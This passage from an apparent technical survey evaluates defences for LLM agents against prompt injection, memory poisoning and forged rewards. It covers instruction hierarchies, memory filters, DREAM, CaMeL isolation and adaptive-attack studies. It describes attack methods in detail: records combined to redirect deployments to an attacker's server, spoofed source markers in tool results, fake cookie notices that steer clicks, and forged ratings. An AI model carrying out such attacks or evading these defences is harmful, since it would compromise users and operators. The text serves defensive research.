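The models remained poor at correcting their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues showed each trained model its own wrong solutions and asked for a revision, it corrected 6–11% of them, up from 0–4%. Many of these problems were probably too hard for the model. But an agent whose memory fills with its own errors faces such problems more often than the kind GASP trained on, which the model already knew how to solve.

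Like the attackers in AT-DPT's easier tests, GPT-5 did not adapt its corruptions after they failed against the trained models. An attacker who could keep trying might find corruptions that still work, as the adaptive attackers did on the bandits. The tests also did not include planted memories, false scores or instructions on web pages. A model that has learned to check a line of algebra can do so from the problem alone, but it has no comparable way to check whether a colleague's email address has changed.

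## Defences outside the model: sources, memory and permitted actions

Adversarial training changes how a policy uses its context. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and control what enters the context, or what the agent can do after reading it. Researchers built most of these defences against planted instructions, so we need to check whether they also help against false rewards and misleading examples.

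### Ranking text by its source

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The operator's rules rank above the user's request, which ranks above text from tools and web pages. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of such conflicts. A successor, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), uses five levels instead of three and penalises serious violations more heavily in training.

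The model learns the ranking, but the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, assigns the labels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also teaches models to trust these labels, because the models in that data almost always obey their system prompts. Mislabelled text therefore gains influence it shouldn't have. Attackers have exploited this by imitating the markers of a higher-ranked source inside a tool result. A harness could also mislabel text on its own, for example by placing retrieved memories in the system prompt, where a planted instruction would carry the operator's authority.

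Correct labels make a model less likely to obey injected instructions, but it may still do so. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite tests of this defence on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means complete success.

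Ranking instructions helps when a web page contains an instruction to make a payment that the user never asked for, because that instruction conflicts with the user's. A false score or a planted record of success doesn't conflict with the user's instructions, since the user wants the agent to learn from its results. Telling the model to ignore everything from tools would block these attacks too, but an agent that ignored its results could not learn in context.

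Agents may also need to follow some instructions they find, such as the steps in a manual. The benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) includes such helpful instructions, and nearly all the defences that had looked near-perfect on older benchmarks struggled on it. Its tasks are also more complex and open-ended, so the instructions may be only part of the reason.

### Checking records before the agent uses them

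A memory system can check a record before storing it or before passing it to the agent. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check on 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5. In some cases the harm comes from a single record, in some from several records together, and in some from a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

Suppose an attacker wants a company's agent to send new software to his server. In one conversation he mentions that the company has two deployment environments, and in another that the newer one is faster. Later he gives his own server's address as the address of the newer one. Each statement looks ordinary, but an agent that retrieves all of them may deploy to the attacker's server. A filter that judges records one at a time would have to reject routine facts about the company or let the attack through, unless it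 could check the address against a trusted list of the company's servers.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent's response matched the attacker's target, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Delayed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
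| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Storage check, source weighting and anomaly filter together | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before storage are inherently weak against combined and delayed attacks. The consistency check's results fit this conclusion well. It removed 89% of successful single-record attacks, but only 56% of combined ones and 64% of delayed ones. The language-model judge's results fit less well, because it removed about three-quarters of the successful attacks in both the single and delayed groups. This would make sense if the delayed records state their conditions openly, because a standing order to copy every month-end report to an outside address already looks suspicious when it is checked for storage.

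Combined attacks seem harder to catch before storage, but they usually work only if the agent retrieves every piece. Source weighting did little against single-record attacks, but it cut the success of combined attacks by two-thirds, presumably by keeping at least one piece out of the context.

To confirm that the records work together, Gao and colleagues removed them from the context and measured how much the response changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the change from removing record $i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change from removing both $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

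$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

When an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it. If removing the first, the second or both produces a change of 1 each time, the interaction is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If each record independently contributes half the effect, the interaction is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The average for combined attacks was 0.176, so the records reinforced each other, though far less than in the first example. Removing the whole group turned 88.9% of the poisoned responses clean, compared with 95.7% for single records, so deletion works well once a defender knows which records to delete.

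The combined defence in the last row of the table only slightly reduced accuracy without poison, from 94.4% to 93.8%. But the poison in this benchmark consists of false facts, preferences, instructions and task states. Gao and colleagues did not test false scores or planted trajectories.

Catching a false score requires a second measurement. A coding agent can rerun the unit tests on a trusted machine before it stores a result. This should help, since the agents in the earlier memory tests did best when they stored only checked attempts. But an agent that learns from customer ratings usually has no correct answer to check them against.

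Storing less also helps. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. They also conclude that existing injection defences fail to cover memory poisoning. That seems a little too strong, because PromptGuard more than halved the attack success rate in tests by Gao and colleagues.

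### Weakening suspicious memories

Some poison will get past any check, so a memory system also needs a way to repair itself. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DREAM, which lowers the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting them. DREAM gives each record a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. When the agent looks for records similar to a new request, DREAM multiplies each record's similarity by its weight, so a record with a low weight rarely reaches the context.

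Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's embedding. It then scores the record on how similar the noisy version is to the original, and on whether it is still closer to the original than to the average of the whole memory. A record counts as suspicious if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Its weight then shrinks by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k\,s)(1 - c),$$

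where $s$ is the suspicion the record has built up and $c$ is the trust it has earned, both between 0 and 1. Trust rises when the agent retrieves the record and then succeeds at its task. With the health-record agent's settings, $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, a record with a suspicion of 0.5 and no trust keeps 9% of its weight after one round. With a trust of 0.9, it keeps 79%.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on two attacks described earlier: AgentPoison, which hides records behind a trigger phrase, and MINJA, which builds up false reasoning through ordinary requests. The table gives percentages for agents using GPT-5.4-mini.

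| Attack and task | Attack success without DREAM | Attack success with DREAM | Accuracy without DREAM | Accuracy with DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | 100.0 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 61.2 |
| MINJA, health records | 90.7 | 1.6 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

DREAM did better than the four other defences in most of these tests. An exception was MINJA on general questions, where a language model that audited the retrieved records stopped every attack but was slightly less accurate than DREAM. DREAM was also the fastest of the five, taking 178 seconds to answer ten queries.

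The method assumes that most records are benign. The threshold depends on the memory's average, so if most records were poisoned, the benign ones might look unusual. An agent can violate this assumption without an attacker if it stores every attempt and fails at most of its tasks, as the health-record agent did in the earlier memory tests.

A threshold of this kind also flags some records in a clean memory. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% fall more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Whether a useful record that has been flagged is kept then depends on its trust.

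The probe is also limited because each embedding represents only the stored request, not the solution beside it. It cannot distinguish a record containing a sound procedure from one containing a dangerous shortcut if both have the same request. Only trust can distinguish them, and trust depends on whether the agent's tasks appear to succeed. DREAM can therefore weaken a planted example or instruction that looks unusual or leads to visible failure, but an attacker who could falsify rewards so that bad results count as successes would protect the planted records from decay.

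One result suggests that DREAM's performance may be fragile. Its score has three terms, and two of them measure the same similarity between the noisy and original embeddings on different scales. Removing one of the two raised AgentPoison's success rate on the health-record agent from 2% to 77%, even though the other remained. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the probe worked could design records to pass it. They think this would be difficult in practice but did not test it.

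Another way to repair a context is to return to an earlier version. In *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026), three language models answer each request. A controller picks the answer that best fits the other answers and the claims it has already accepted. If the context drifts too far, the controller restores the last version it validated. No injection succeeded at the controller level in 500 turns, but the controller needed to restore the context in only two of them (0.4%), so the test gives very little evidence about how well restoring works.

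### Limiting what untrusted data can cause

A developer can also assume that some poison will reach the model, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this with two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a planning model turns the user's request into a Python program that sets which tools the agent will call and in what order. A quarantined model reads web pages, emails and other untrusted data, and fills in values the program needs. The planning model does not read this data, so an instruction hidden in it cannot add a step to the program.

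The data can still supply a harmful value, such as an attacker's email address, so CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it before a sensitive tool call. This can stop attacks that a list of permitted tools would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injection that could make an agent with permission to send email include private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from.

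CaMeL has moderate drawbacks on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

The design reduces performance much more when the agent has to operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted it to this setting in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every pop-up and error message in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the isolated system solved 28% of the tasks that Claude had solved without isolation. The paper's headline figure is 57%, with a task counted as solved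 if any of five plans worked.

The protection also depends on correct labels. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system treats it as the user's own. An agent's memory has to store each record's source, because *MemoryDojo* showed that poison from a tool result can return in later sessions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, so buyers have reason to check the exceptions closely.

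Strict isolation protects the planner from false rewards and bad examples by keeping it from reading the record, but this also prevents it from learning in context from accurate rewards and good examples. If the planner does read the record, limits on actions still stop some of the damage. They could prevent an agent that imitates MemoryGraft's planted successes from uploading data to an outside server, but they would not stop it from skipping a file check unless a rule required that check before the next step.

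### Ten approved hotels

Suppose a company lets its travel agent book any of ten approved hotels. The planner writes a program that collects their guest ratings and books the hotel with the highest average. If someone forges enough ratings to put the worst hotel first, the program will book that hotel, even though it runs exactly as the planner wrote it and takes only permitted actions.

Foerster and colleagues describe a similar attack, which they call branch steering. In one version, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. Each check failed against at least one version of the attack. Their system left out CaMeL's checks on where data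 came from, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because a click can do almost anything.

Those checks would not easily protect the hotel booking either. A rule could refuse any booking that depends on guest ratings, but honest and forged ratings come from the same website, so the rule would also refuse bookings based on honest ratings. The agent could ask the traveller to confirm, but that helps only if the traveller knows something about the hotels that the ratings do not show.

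The list does limit the harm. If $\mu_i$ is the true value of a stay at hotel $i$ and $A$ is the set of approved hotels, the attack can cost the traveller at most

$$\max_{i \in A}\mu_i - \min_{i \in A}\mu_i$$

per booking. Without the list, the agent might have sent the company's money to a hotel that does not exist. With values from 0.5 to 0.9, the most a forged rating can cost is 0.4 per trip.

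This limit applies to each booking separately, so over 50 trips the regret could reach 20. The company could reduce this regret by removing the worst hotels from the approved list, but it would need reliable evidence to identify them, which the agent lacked. A shorter list also limits how much honest ratings can improve the agent's choice. With only one approved hotel, neither forged nor genuine ratings can affect the booking.

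To choose better from the list, the agent needs either better evidence, such as reports from the company's own travellers, or a policy that discounts implausible rewards, as AT-DPT does for bandits.

### Attackers who adapt

Most published results for these defences come from tests against a fixed set of attacks, many of them older than the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead let attackers revise their attempts against 12 defences until something worked. Some of the defences were meant to stop injection, and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The methods included special prompts, extra training, separate detectors and hidden test signals. Original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the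 12.

Two of the defences used prompts to help the model keep to the user's task. Existing attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

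Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, let them see how confident the detector was. Many real attackers have less computing power and information, and the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also argue that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection, while training against attacks that keep improving has worked in other fields, at least for the kinds of attack included. The bandit results are consistent with this, since AT-DPT resisted attackers like those in its training but did badly against adaptive ones.

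Nasr and colleagues did not test defences like CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of a related system, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that allow only what the task needs. Progent lowered attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the adapted attack came from a single handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues consider the result consistent with fixed rules being harder to get around than detectors, but not proof that they are.

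Developers also measure how often injections succeed against their own models. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments where the attacker could adapt. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate would have risen faster, to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, if every attempt had the same 4.7% chance against every target. This suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the rate as climbing towards certainty.

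An attacker who can plant text on many pages may get those hundred attempts with little effort, so the single-attempt figure can make an agent look safer than it is. The Anthropic figures and the Progent test cover planted instructions, not how often false feedback or planted experience would change the agent's behaviour.
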